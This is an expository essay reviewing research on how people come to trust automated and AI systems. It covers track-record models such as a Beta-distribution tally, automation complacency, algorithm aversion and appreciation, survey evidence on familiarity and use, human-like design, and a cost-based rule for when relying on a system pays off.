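A system's record can be hard to read because people must decide what each success or failure means. In two 1996 experiments on a similar simulated process, Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators therefore considered more than the automation's practical effects, and treated a harmless error as evidence of what it might do later.

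Other experiments fit this reading. Lee and See cite evidence that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they already know about the fault. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a finding by Madhavan and others that operators judge automation more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at difficult ones. The pharmacist might forgive a system for missing an obscure interaction, but if it missed one she learned as a student, she would wonder what else it had missed.

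People also limit how far their distrust spreads after a failure. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. This seems sensible, since two functions of one pump controller may well share a defect. In Lee and Moray's plant, participants rated the automation's performance, process and purpose separately, and a fault affected the process rating most, apparently because they took it as evidence about how the controller worked.

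### Whether faith comes first

Muir and Moray also tested the order in which trust develops. The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna had proposed that trust in close relationships rests at first on predictability, the ability to anticipate what the other person will do. Later it rests on dependability, a judgement about the person's consistency, and finally on faith, a general belief that one can rely on them. Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order, so she and Moray examined which of the three judgements best predicted an operator's overall trust at each point.

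The results showed the opposite order, with faith mattering first, then dependability, and finally predictability. The written description of the automation's purpose had given operators grounds for faith before they had seen how it performed. The familiarity account can explain how trust changes with experience, but not where this early trust came from.

That finding may not be stable, however. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates, who completed a training programme and then ran a simulated pasteuriser with various errors. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. These participants also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the operators in 1996. The difference might reflect 25 years of growing experience with automation, but two experiments aren't enough to tell.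 The replication fits the familiarity account better, because people can judge dependability by what a machine has done, and these students had already seen some of that in training.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model around three earlier findings: present trust depends on past trust, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it settles down with repeated use. They represent a person's trust at any moment as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. The model's prediction is the mean of the curve:

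Predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, wˢ, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, wᶠ, to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person thought before seeing any results.

Suppose the pharmacist starts with α = 2 and β = 1, and weights each success by 1 and each failure by 3.

| Point in the record | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any results | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
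| After nine successes | 11 | 1 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| After eight more successes | 19 | 4 | 0.83 |
| After 33 more successes in all | 44 | 4 | 0.92 |

One failure undoes nearly three-quarters of the trust gained from nine successes. Recovering that loss takes 33 more successes, and the first eight recover half of it. In the time-series equation, by contrast, the effect of a fault fades at a fixed rate, however long the record is.

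In the tally, a failure lowers trust less when more evidence came before it, so trust settles as the record grows. If the first warning had been wrong, trust would have halved, from 0.67 to 0.33. After 100 successes, a failure would lower it only from 0.99 to 0.96.

It doesn't necessarily settle at the right level. If a system succeeds with probability r, trust in the long run approaches

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

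For a system that is right 90% of the time, the pharmacist's trust approaches 0.75. It would approach 0.90 if she weighted failures and successes equally. If we treat trust as an estimate of accuracy, anyone who gives failures more weight will underestimate the system however long they use it. There may be a good reason for the extra weight, since a missed interaction can do far more harm than a correct warning does good. But her trust then depends on the stakes as well as her familiarity with the system's record.

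Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with 39 participants. Each steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers formed initial expectations from the other 38 participants' data, then adjusted those expectations using the person's first ten ratings and a new rating every ten trials.

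Guo and Yang's model predicted trust with an average error of about 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. Guo and Yang had altered the other two models to use only the drones' performance, which put Optimo at a disadvantage because it was designed to use people's behaviour as well. Their own model's predictions depended on participants' recent ratings as well as the drones' record. Its average error was 0.059 when new ratings arrived every two trials and 0.085 when they arrived every 25.

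Most participants behaved roughly as the model predicts, but "oscillators" reported trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four people reported very low trust almost all the time, whatever the drones did. A theory based on the record explains little about their trust, so something else must have determined it.

Order also makes no difference in the model. Nine successes followed by a failure leave the same α and β as a failure followed by nine successes. Yet Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people whose early experience was of an unreliable system trusted and used it less even after it improved. The feedback cycle could reconcile the model with this finding. Suppose an operator uses an automatic controller only while her trust is above 0.5. If it fails at the first attempt, her trust falls to 0.33 and she switches it off, so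 she never sees the nine successes that would have followed. If those successes had come first, the same failure would have left her trust at 0.73, and she would have kept using it.

Some studies also suggest that trust drops abruptly below a certain level of reliability, which the simple tally does not predict. Estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, depending on the system and the setting, so no single figure is a safe target for designers.

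### When the record misleads

In the cases so far, the user saw each result and knew whether it was right. In ordinary use, this becomes less likely as a system succeeds and earns the user's trust. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee found that they monitored untrusted automation more often. A trusted system can therefore keep making mistakes without losing its users' trust.

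Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this problem, often called automation complacency, in 1993. According to Lee and See, people who had to monitor highly reliable automation alongside other tasks became worse at detecting its failures. In an earlier study, people who only had to monitor had detected almost all failures. Later experiments found the same result as the 1993 study, one with experienced pilots and another with rare failures, which addresses the objections that the 1993 participants were inexperienced or that the failures were unrealistically frequent.

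Practice at the task can interrupt the decline. In a 1996 flight simulation, Parasuraman and colleagues had some participants take over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes. Afterwards, those participants were substantially better at detecting failures of the automation than those who had never taken over. But imperfect monitoring isn't always a mistake. Moray argued in 2003 that people may be weighing the effort of checking against the chance of finding a failure. For example, a pharmacist who checked every warning from a system that was almost never wrong would have little time for her patients.

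However, she may remember unchecked warnings as correct. Suppose 20 of 500 warnings are wrong, and she has the same starting values and weights as before. If she checked them all, the tally would put her trust at 0.89, below the system's true accuracy of 0.96. If she checked one in ten and assumed the rest were right, she would find about two errors and her trust would reach 0.99, above the true accuracy.

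Heavy workloads make checking harder, and they may also affect what people learn from the results they do see. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how trust changes from one trial to the next when people make decisions with AI. It reports evidence that cognitive load, the demand a task places on attention and memory, affects some ways of updating trust and not others. If so, busy users may differ from attentive ones in how they update their trust, not only in how quickly they do it.

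Checking a system's output helps only if the person eventually learns whether it was right. Guo and Yang's model assumes that a person learns this immediately, which they list among its limitations. The pharmacist often learns late or not at all. She also notices false warnings more easily than missed interactions, because a false warning appears on her screen and wastes her time, while a missed interaction gives her nothing to judge. She may complain about false alarms for years without knowing that the system's worst weakness is the interactions it misses.

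Even a complete and accurate record can go out of date. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, asked 116 people to inspect a road for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. Automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather but only 50% in bad weather, when people could do better themselves. An on-screen indicator always showed the reliability of the automatic inspection. Participants who had only this indicator did not change their behaviour when they were relying on the drone too much.

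Other participants also received a prompt when they chose automatic inspection in bad weather after doing so at one of the previous two checkpoints. The prompt was a warning sign, a falling tone, a short written caution or a cartoon drone with expressive eyes. These prompts significantly changed people's choices, and one of the four groups that received them scored significantly higher on sensitivity, a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes a signal from noise. However, the method requires software that can detect when the automation has become worse than the person, and outside a simulation perhaps nobody knows when that has happened.

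An AI system can change in the same way when its developer updates the underlying model, but without a visible sign such as bad weather to alert users. Guo and Yang's model, which assumes constant ability, can be used to estimate the effect on trust. Suppose the pharmacist has seen 95 correct warnings and five false ones, which puts her trust at 0.86. An update then lowers the system's accuracy to 70%. After 20 more warnings, six of them false, her trust is still 0.77. A new colleague who had seen only those 20 warnings would have a trust level of 0.46. The pharmacist's long experience protected her from overreacting to a single error, but it now makes her slower than a beginner to notice that the system has become worse.

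### Aversion after errors, appreciation before them

Other research suggests that people forgive machines too little, the opposite of complacency. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave people a choice between forecasts by a statistical model and by a human. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this effect algorithm aversion.

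Suppose someone sees a model get eight out of ten forecasts right and a person get six. If she starts from the same values for both and weights their records in the same way, she will trust the model more. To trust the person more, she must count the model's errors more heavily. For example, if she gives the model's failures a weight of 3 and the person's a weight of 1, her trust would be 0.59 in the model and 0.62 in the person. It is still unclear why she would use different weights.

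One reason people may react more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's is that they expect machines to be perfect. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who began with this expectation tended to stop using automation once they found that it made mistakes. People already expect human forecasters to make errors, so they learn less from seeing one. Their use of machines may also depend more on trust than their use of human partners does. In Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan's experiments with a simulated plant, reported in *The dynamics of trust*, trust affected the delegation of tasks to automatic and human partners in the same way, but the effect was weaker for human partners. If so, the same loss of trust would reduce delegation to a machine more than to a person.

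In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published findings that seem to contradict algorithm aversion. Their participants made numerical judgements, received advice and could then revise their answers. They moved further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm than towards advice they thought came from people. This effect, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation, was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with experience of forecasting.

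Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation contradict each other less than their names suggest. Logg and her colleagues measured how people respond to an algorithm whose mistakes they have not seen, whereas the participants who rejected the model in the 2015 experiments had seen it make mistakes. A person can think highly of algorithms in general and still abandon a particular one after a visible error. People may also think highly of an algorithm compared with a stranger but less highly of it compared with themselves, so self-confidence matters here too.

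This reconciliation does not explain complacency, since the operators in those studies also had experience of the system. The most likely difference is whether they noticed its errors. Users become averse to a system only after they recognise that it has made a mistake. They become complacent when a long run of good results leads them to stop looking for mistakes. The same pharmacist could therefore ignore a system after one embarrassing false alarm, then start using it again and later miss a series of less obvious mistakes.

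Visible mistakes also damage trust in humans. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 participants plan a term's courses with a simulated academic advisor. The advisor worked alone, asked an AI assistant to verify the plan, or had an AI assistant automatically monitoring the conversation. In some versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course. All participants ended up with a valid schedule, but the advisor's errors still reduced their trust in the advisor and their willingness to use the advisor again. When the AI assistant caught the error, trust in the assistant did not rise.

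The AI assistant made no mistakes that could be compared with the advisor's, so the experiment does not test algorithm aversion. It does show that a success the user sees need not count in a system's favour. Participants dealt with the advisor and still held the advisor responsible. Each participant also had only one session, too short for the assistant to build much of a record.

Trust can recover at least partly after a visible error. Kim and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which an AI adviser's conspicuous mistakes sharply reduced trust and later corrections partly restored it. This is compatible with the Beta model, in which trust climbs slowly, although an explicit correction gives people more information than another routine success does. It may indicate that the cause of the error is gone.

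### Telling people about accuracy and limits

Telling users how good a system is may influence them less than their own experience, even though it seems simpler than relying on a record that is slow to build and easy to misread. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a study of explainable AI, cites earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed often affected their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they were told. Participants also went on ignoring Okamura and Yamada's reliability indicator, even though its figure was correct and current.

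Ventura and colleagues then tested what to tell people before they start using an AI system. They showed 418 adults in the United Kingdom the output of a system that checks images of skin lesions for melanoma. Each participant judged 15 cases, and for each one saw a melanoma score, a score for the reliability of the prediction, and a map of the image areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the system's prediction.

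The type of example made no reliable difference. Participants who learned about the system's sensitivity to small distortions rated individual cases differently from those who had seen no examples. But for trust in individual predictions, the effect on calibration was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, each using a different measure of the system's performance. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the differences disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' prior knowledge, familiarity with similar systems and tendency to trust AI.

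The cases that participants saw appeared to matter far more than the introductory information. There were five sets of 15 cases, and the set explained on average 30.6% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the system's actual performance, while the introductory information explained another 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that hands-on experience had the greatest influence.

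That comparison probably overstates the effect of experience. The researchers measured most of these departures against the system's performance on the participant's own set of cases. If everyone had rated their trust at 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, the departures would still have differed between sets because the system did better on some sets than on others. The effects were closer in size for the trust ratings themselves, where the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductory information another 5.4%.

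The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. They had expected it to, but participants had little to learn from because only the researchers knew which predictions were correct. Participants could compare the scores and maps with each other and with a human expert's outline of the lesion, but they could not count the system's successes and failures. The study is therefore a poor test of whether people learn from a system's record, but a better guide to what happens when people use a medical app at home and never find out whether it was right.

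Information about a system's limits seems to work better when people can connect it to particular cases. Kim and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and others in which feedback about a system's limitations and the nature of its errors helped people avoid both overreliance and disuse. The operators who kept using automation with a known fault had similar knowledge. The skin-lesion participants learned that small distortions could mislead the system, but not which of the 15 predictions would have changed, so they had reason to be cautious but couldn't tell which predictions to doubt. By contrast, a pharmacist who hears that her system is unreliable for patients with poor kidney function can check the patient's kidney results before deciding whether to believe a warning.

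## Familiarity without a tested record: use, knowledge and human-like manner

Suppose the hospital replaces the pharmacist's warning system with a new AI assistant that also answers questions in ordinary language. She has no record of its results, but she may feel that she knows it because she has used a chatbot at home for two years, has read about how such systems learn from text, and finds that the assistant writes like a helpful colleague. Surveys often group frequent use, technical knowledge and ease with a human-like system together as familiarity, but these are different things, and she can have any of them without ever finding out whether an answer was right.

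Frequent users learn that a chatbot is quick and saves effort, and they may take these benefits as signs of accuracy. Use can also become a habit, so that they no longer consider the alternatives and have what Luhmann calls confidence. Technical knowledge may give users good reasons to expect such systems to work, but a little of it may also lead them to overestimate how well they can judge the systems. When an assistant has a human-like manner, users may judge it as they would a person, taking politeness as a sign of good intentions and fluency as a sign of competence.

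Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, borrow a distinction from the communication researcher Sundar between two ways people judge a system. They can judge it by the signals its interface displays (the cue route) or by engaging with it (the action route). Learning from a system's errors belongs to the action route. Someone who never checks a system's answers learns mainly from cues, even if she uses it every day.

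### Cars, surgery, weapons and cyber defence

*Adopting AI* (2023), by Horowitz, Kahn, Macdonald and Schneider, draws on two surveys of 1,000 US adults each, from 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Respondents rated their support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). In 2020 average support ranged from 2.03 for weapons to 2.41 for vehicles, so the public leaned slightly against all four.

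The 2020 survey also scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People earned points for using AI at home or at work, for seeing themselves as users of algorithms when a service like Netflix suggested films, and for answering two questions about AI methods correctly. About 65% scored 0 or 1. High scorers were more supportive than low scorers of autonomous vehicles (by 9%), surgery (10%) and cyber defence (6%), after adjustment for demographic differences. Support for autonomous weapons had no significant relationship with the score. This makes sense if people object to the purpose of such weapons, because good experiences with other uses of AI would not address that objection.

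Splitting the score into its parts shows that support was linked more clearly to using AI than to knowing about it. People who used AI at home or work were more supportive of its use in vehicles, surgery and even weapons, and people who used algorithms to choose music and films were more supportive of every application except weapons. Correct answers to the knowledge questions had no significant relationship with support for any of the four applications, though the researchers suggest the questions may have been too hard to distinguish people who knew more from those who knew less.

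Horowitz and his co-authors also conclude that familiarity with a task can lower support for using AI to do it, because people are less willing to hand over something they already do themselves. Their best evidence concerns ride-hailing apps, whose users already let someone else drive. More than 60% of users supported autonomous vehicles, compared with 42% of people who had never used such an app. A large difference remained after adjusting for demographics and familiarity with AI. But app users may just be more willing to try new kinds of transport, regardless of whether they usually drive themselves.

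Two other tests gave the idea little support. People without a driving licence favoured autonomous vehicles slightly more than drivers did (2.52 against 2.37), but there were only 123 of them and the difference was not significant. If the idea were right, autonomous surgery should also have been more popular than autonomous vehicles, because patients always leave surgery to someone else, but it was not.

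Supporting a technology is also not the same as trusting it. In 2020, respondents scored 2.41 for supporting autonomous vehicles but only 2.19 for willingness to ride in one. Trust requires having something to lose if the technology fails, and a person who favours self-driving cars for other people has little to lose.

### What a little knowledge does

How people respond to advice on a particular task may be a better test of trust than their support for AI in general. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds, they gave an answer, then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation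 was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people's background in it increased. People who know nothing about AI would be wary, people who know a little would be overconfident, and people who know a lot would be more discerning. The idea comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The researchers measured familiarity by where people had heard or read about AI, knowledge by two quiz questions, and experience by programming and the use of applications that people recognised as AI. The table gives the estimated chance that someone changed an answer after receiving AI advice.

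| Measure of background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern matches the prediction, but it is weaker evidence about automation bias (overreliance on automated advice) because the figures count right and wrong advice together. Respondents also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so a high rate of switching is not necessarily a fault. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is also little data at the top of the scale.

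A further analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. It looks at people who had done badly in practice and measures how often changing their answers improved them. About half of the changes were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. So knowledge of AI may help people tell good advice from bad even where it has little effect on how much advice they take.

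In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets scored almost twice as high on knowledge of AI, but their trust in it was nearly the same (0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations, compared with 23% for the comparison group. They did so nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training, while the comparison group did so about equally often in both cases.

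Despite the similar trust scores, cadets were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for AI and to find it exciting, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. Ideally, knowledge would produce this kind of trust, which is favourable in general and responsive to evidence about the particular system.

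Knowledge may not have produced this difference. The cadets had military training, and three years of rapid change in AI separated the two surveys. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct compared with 52% for the other group. People who can already identify the aircraft need advice less and have more reason to reject it when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have shown what caused the difference.

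Knowledge can also reduce the wish to use AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this in cross-country data and six further studies, although people in four surveys expected the opposite. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity to AI, This Study Finds* defines literacy as objective knowledge about AI and receptivity as interest in having AI complete tasks. Neither people's views of AI's capability and ethics nor their fear of its effect on humanity explained the result.

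Longoni and her co-authors attribute the link between low AI literacy and receptivity to awe. People who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical when it does something that seems to require distinctly human qualities. The link therefore depends on whether the task seems to require such qualities, as writing a poem might and adding up a column of figures would not. They suggest that explaining AI to people may make it less appealing. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that selling AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate it.

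These findings concern different outcomes, so they conflict less than they appear to. Tully and colleagues measured how much people wanted to use AI, Horowitz and Kahn measured how people responded to advice, and the cadets' trust scores measured an attitude. A person may be eager to try something that astonishes her without believing that it is accurate. But the findings do rule out a simple version of the familiarity account in which every increase in knowledge makes people trust AI more.

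### More use, about the same trust

The case that use builds trust is stronger than the case that knowledge does, and companies that sell AI would benefit if it were true. Edelman, a public relations firm, concludes in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), its autumn poll of five countries, that hands-on experience is the fastest route to trust. Trust in AI stood at 87% in China, 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States. In four of the five countries, employees who said that AI had helped them find solutions at work were 26 to 46 percentage points more likely to trust it than those who said it had made no difference.

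The comparison does not quite test this, because it sets people who report a benefit against people who report none, and both groups may have used AI equally often. People who found AI useful are likely to think better of it. Edelman also infers that distrust is largely imagined, because only 18% of those who reject AI report a bad experience with it. But people who avoid AI have little chance of a bad experience with it, and they may object to it for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs.

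Polls by Quinnipiac University, reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, seem to contradict Edelman. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of US adults who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time stayed near 21%. The share who thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. People became more pessimistic about AI's effects, but their trust in its information did not fall, despite the article's headline.

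A survey by AP-NORC (2026), a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, found a slightly different trend. Daily use of chatbots among US adults rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in summer 2026, and use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15%. About half (49%) had little or no confidence that information from these sources was reliable and factual, but confidence had improved somewhat since 2024. Part of that improvement may be justified, since the systems became more capable over those two years.

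Flat trust in the Quinnipiac polls is weaker evidence against Edelman's findings than it first appears. Suppose that starting to use AI raises a person's chance of trusting it by 26 to 46 points, the largest effect consistent with Edelman's figures. The share of Americans who had never used AI fell only from 33% to 27%, so about 6% were new users. This would raise trust in the whole population by 1.6 to 2.8 points, which is less than the latest poll's margin of error of 3.3 points. If we instead count the 14% who started using AI for research, the expected rise is 3.6 to 6.4 points, and a poll might detect the upper end of that range. The polls therefore make a very large effect of use unlikely but are consistent with a moderate one.

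They do show that use can spread without much trust. Familiarity doesn't necessarily make people optimistic either. The youngest adults in Quinnipiac's poll report the greatest familiarity with AI tools, yet 81% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, a larger share than in any older generation.

### Which comes first

All these surveys compare different people at one time, or different samples at different times. If users trust AI more than non-users, use may have raised their trust, or trust may have led them to use it. Suppose 40 of 100 people trust AI before any of them has tried it. Then 30 of those 40 start using it, as do 15 of the other 60. A pollster would later find that 67% of users trust AI and only 18% of non-users do, even though nobody's trust has changed.

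Edelman says that people who use AI more come to trust it more, and also that people who trust it more adopt it faster. Either process, or both together, could produce the observed gap.

People also stop using AI after bad experiences. Someone who tries a chatbot, catches it inventing a reference and gives up will appear in a later survey as a non-user who distrusts AI. The remaining users have had better experiences or have lower standards, so their average trust can rise even if none of them trusts AI more than before.

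A third factor may drive both use and trust. A young office worker whose colleagues admire AI has more opportunities to use it and more reason to think well of it. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), India and Nigeria rank highest on both trust in AI and its use at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are low on both, but these countries also differ in age, income, regulation and much else. In the same report, 84% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the US public. Expertise may have made the experts optimistic, but optimists are also more likely to choose a career in AI.

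Following the same people over time would at least show which changed first. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. On the harder of four mathematical problems, people remained confident that their solutions were correct but became less confident that they could prove it. On the hardest problem, accuracy was 48%, and belief that the solution was right exceeded it by almost 35 points.

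Use without checking might produce misplaced trust in this way, but the evidence is thin. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people left and others joined, and there was no comparison group. Daily use rose from 52% (11 of 21 people) to 96% (22 of 23).

Use can also lower trust when users can check the system's output. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, an interview study, radiologists were at first cautiously willing to try an AI system. After working with it, trainee specialists complained of false positives, too much output and missed findings, and trust declined. One called the system "too junior at the moment". Radiologists can compare a system's output with the scan, so using it gave them a record of its results. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject usually has nothing similar to check the answer against.

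Randomised experiments avoid self-selection into AI use because researchers assign people's experiences at random. In the spring of 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, randomly assigned 1,491 US adults to read short news texts about advances in either AI or other sciences. The texts covered linguistics, medicine and dating. People trusted the AI advances less than the others in all three fields, and the difference was smallest in medicine and largest in dating.

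The experiment isolates a reaction to AI itself, to the extent that the paired texts were otherwise comparable. It does not show that reading about AI lowered anyone's trust in it, because every group read something, and it provides little evidence about use. To test Edelman's claim, an experimenter would have to give a random half of a group of non-users regular access to an AI system and measure everyone's trust before and after. A third group that had access and also learned which answers were right would show whether trust depends on use itself or only on the track record that use can reveal.

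### Systems that talk like people

People may be at ease with a conversational system the first time they use it because they have talked to other people all their lives. Mao and colleagues cite a review of 65 articles in which the factors associated with trust in AI included a system's performance and anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to it. An overall trust score cannot show what people infer from a system's human-like manner, so Mao and colleagues measured ability, integrity and benevolence separately.

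The researchers ran their experiment in July 2026 with 270 US Reddit users. Each participant saw the same post and comments about COVID-19 vaccines, beside a panel labelled as an AI assistant. For some, the assistant only summarised the post, and for others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. Half the participants saw a short explanation of why it had produced its output. The researchers had prepared and checked all the text in advance, so participants could not learn from the extra tasks or the explanation how often the assistant was right.

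Participants who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more things, but they did not reliably think it more intelligent, more like a person or more trustworthy in any of the three respects. The explanation had no reliable effect either. It seemed at first to raise perceived benevolence slightly, but the effect was no longer reliable after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, which guards against chance findings. This suggests that showing people what an assistant can do does not easily make them trust it, at least after one brief encounter.

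Participants' impressions of the assistant were more closely tied to trust. Those who thought it intelligent rated it higher on all three dimensions, especially ability. Among people who found it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more like a person rated it higher on benevolence, meaning that it had their interests at heart (a standardised coefficient of 0.34). Their ratings of its integrity and ability were hardly different (0.07 and 0.02).

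Mao and colleagues did not vary how human the assistant seemed, and they measured all these impressions in one questionnaire, so people may have come to see the assistant as a person because they believed it cared about them. The assistant, a panel beside a web page, also scored low for human-likeness, averaging 2.6 out of 7, and a system that holds a conversation might have different effects. Still, the pattern agrees with earlier work they cite, in which other social cues mainly affected perceived benevolence.

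Everett and colleagues argue that trust in AI is about morality as well as performance. A warm manner may change what the pharmacist thinks of the assistant's intentions, but she can't judge from it whether the assistant's drug data are current.

Mao and colleagues did not measure reliance, but the earlier example of 100 answers shows how a friendlier tone might affect it. User B rejected eight right answers and 16 wrong ones. Suppose a friendlier tone leads her to accept half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers she would have rejected. Her score falls from 81.6 to 80.8, because the eight extra wrong answers she accepts outweigh the four extra right ones. User C, who rejected answers almost at random, rejected 19 right ones and only five wrong ones. The same change raises C's score from 64 to 72. A pleasant manner can therefore help people who reject too many answers and harm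 people who were choosing well, but it can't help either group tell which answers to reject, because it accompanies every answer.

Human-like design may also make people's trust more resistant to a drop in a system's reliability, according to evidence cited by Mao and colleagues. That would be useful after a brief fault, when people might otherwise abandon a good system, but it would prolong overreliance after a lasting decline.

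These effects might weaken as people get used to a system. Mao and colleagues describe a recent replication in which people's social responses to desktop computers were narrower than earlier work had suggested, perhaps because these machines are no longer new. If the same holds for conversational AI, the assistant's manner would influence the pharmacist most in her first weeks with it, when she has seen the fewest of its mistakes.

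## Weighing accuracy, effort and stakes

Familiarity, however a person comes by it, leaves out what she stands to gain or lose. On the calculation account, the pharmacist relies on her new assistant when she expects this to cost less than working out the answer herself. Her choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the assistant is right.
- q is the probability that she would be right on her own.
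- c is the cost of doing the work herself.
- L is the cost of an error.

Accepting the assistant's answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and doing the work herself has an expected cost of c + (1 − q)L. Relying is therefore cheaper when

p > q − c/L

Suppose a doctor asks her whether a patient can take two drugs together. The AI assistant answers such questions correctly 85% of the time. If she spends five minutes looking the drugs up herself, she is right 95% of the time. The table also gives the harm from an error in minutes.

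| | An error costs 30 minutes | An error costs 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of accepting the answer | 4.5 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Expected cost of looking it up | 6.5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Accuracy the assistant needs | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cheaper choice | Accept the answer | Look it up |

Relying on the system and looking everything up take the same time on average when each error loses her 50 minutes. If an error loses her less than that, it is reasonable for her to rely on a system that is less accurate than she is. In the 30-minute case, she makes three times as many errors as she would by looking everything up. Every one of them counts as overreliance under the usual measures, even though she saves an average of two minutes per question.

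The rule does not specify whose losses to count. If an error takes 30 minutes of her time and does the patient harm equivalent to another 270 minutes, accepting the answer saves her time but is the wrong choice for the hospital, which also has to count the harm to the patient.

Relying on an assistant also takes effort. Lee and See, citing Kirlik, point out that operators may leave off automation they trust because turning it on takes more effort than it is worth. If using the assistant takes effort e, the condition becomes p > q − (c − e)/L. A minute spent typing the question would raise the pharmacist's threshold in the 30-minute case from 0.78 to 0.82.

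### Trust against self-confidence

If both options take the same effort, a person following the rule should use the more accurate one. She can only estimate accuracy, so she should use a system when her trust in it exceeds her confidence in herself. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that operators of their simulated pasteurisation plant generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise.

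Lee repeated the experiment with different faults, and trust and self-confidence again described how people used the automatic controllers. The rule allows for the personal biases in his time-series model, since someone who finds manual control tiring should accept a slightly less accurate machine. But the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they may have reflected a liking or dislike of machines more than the effort of manual control.

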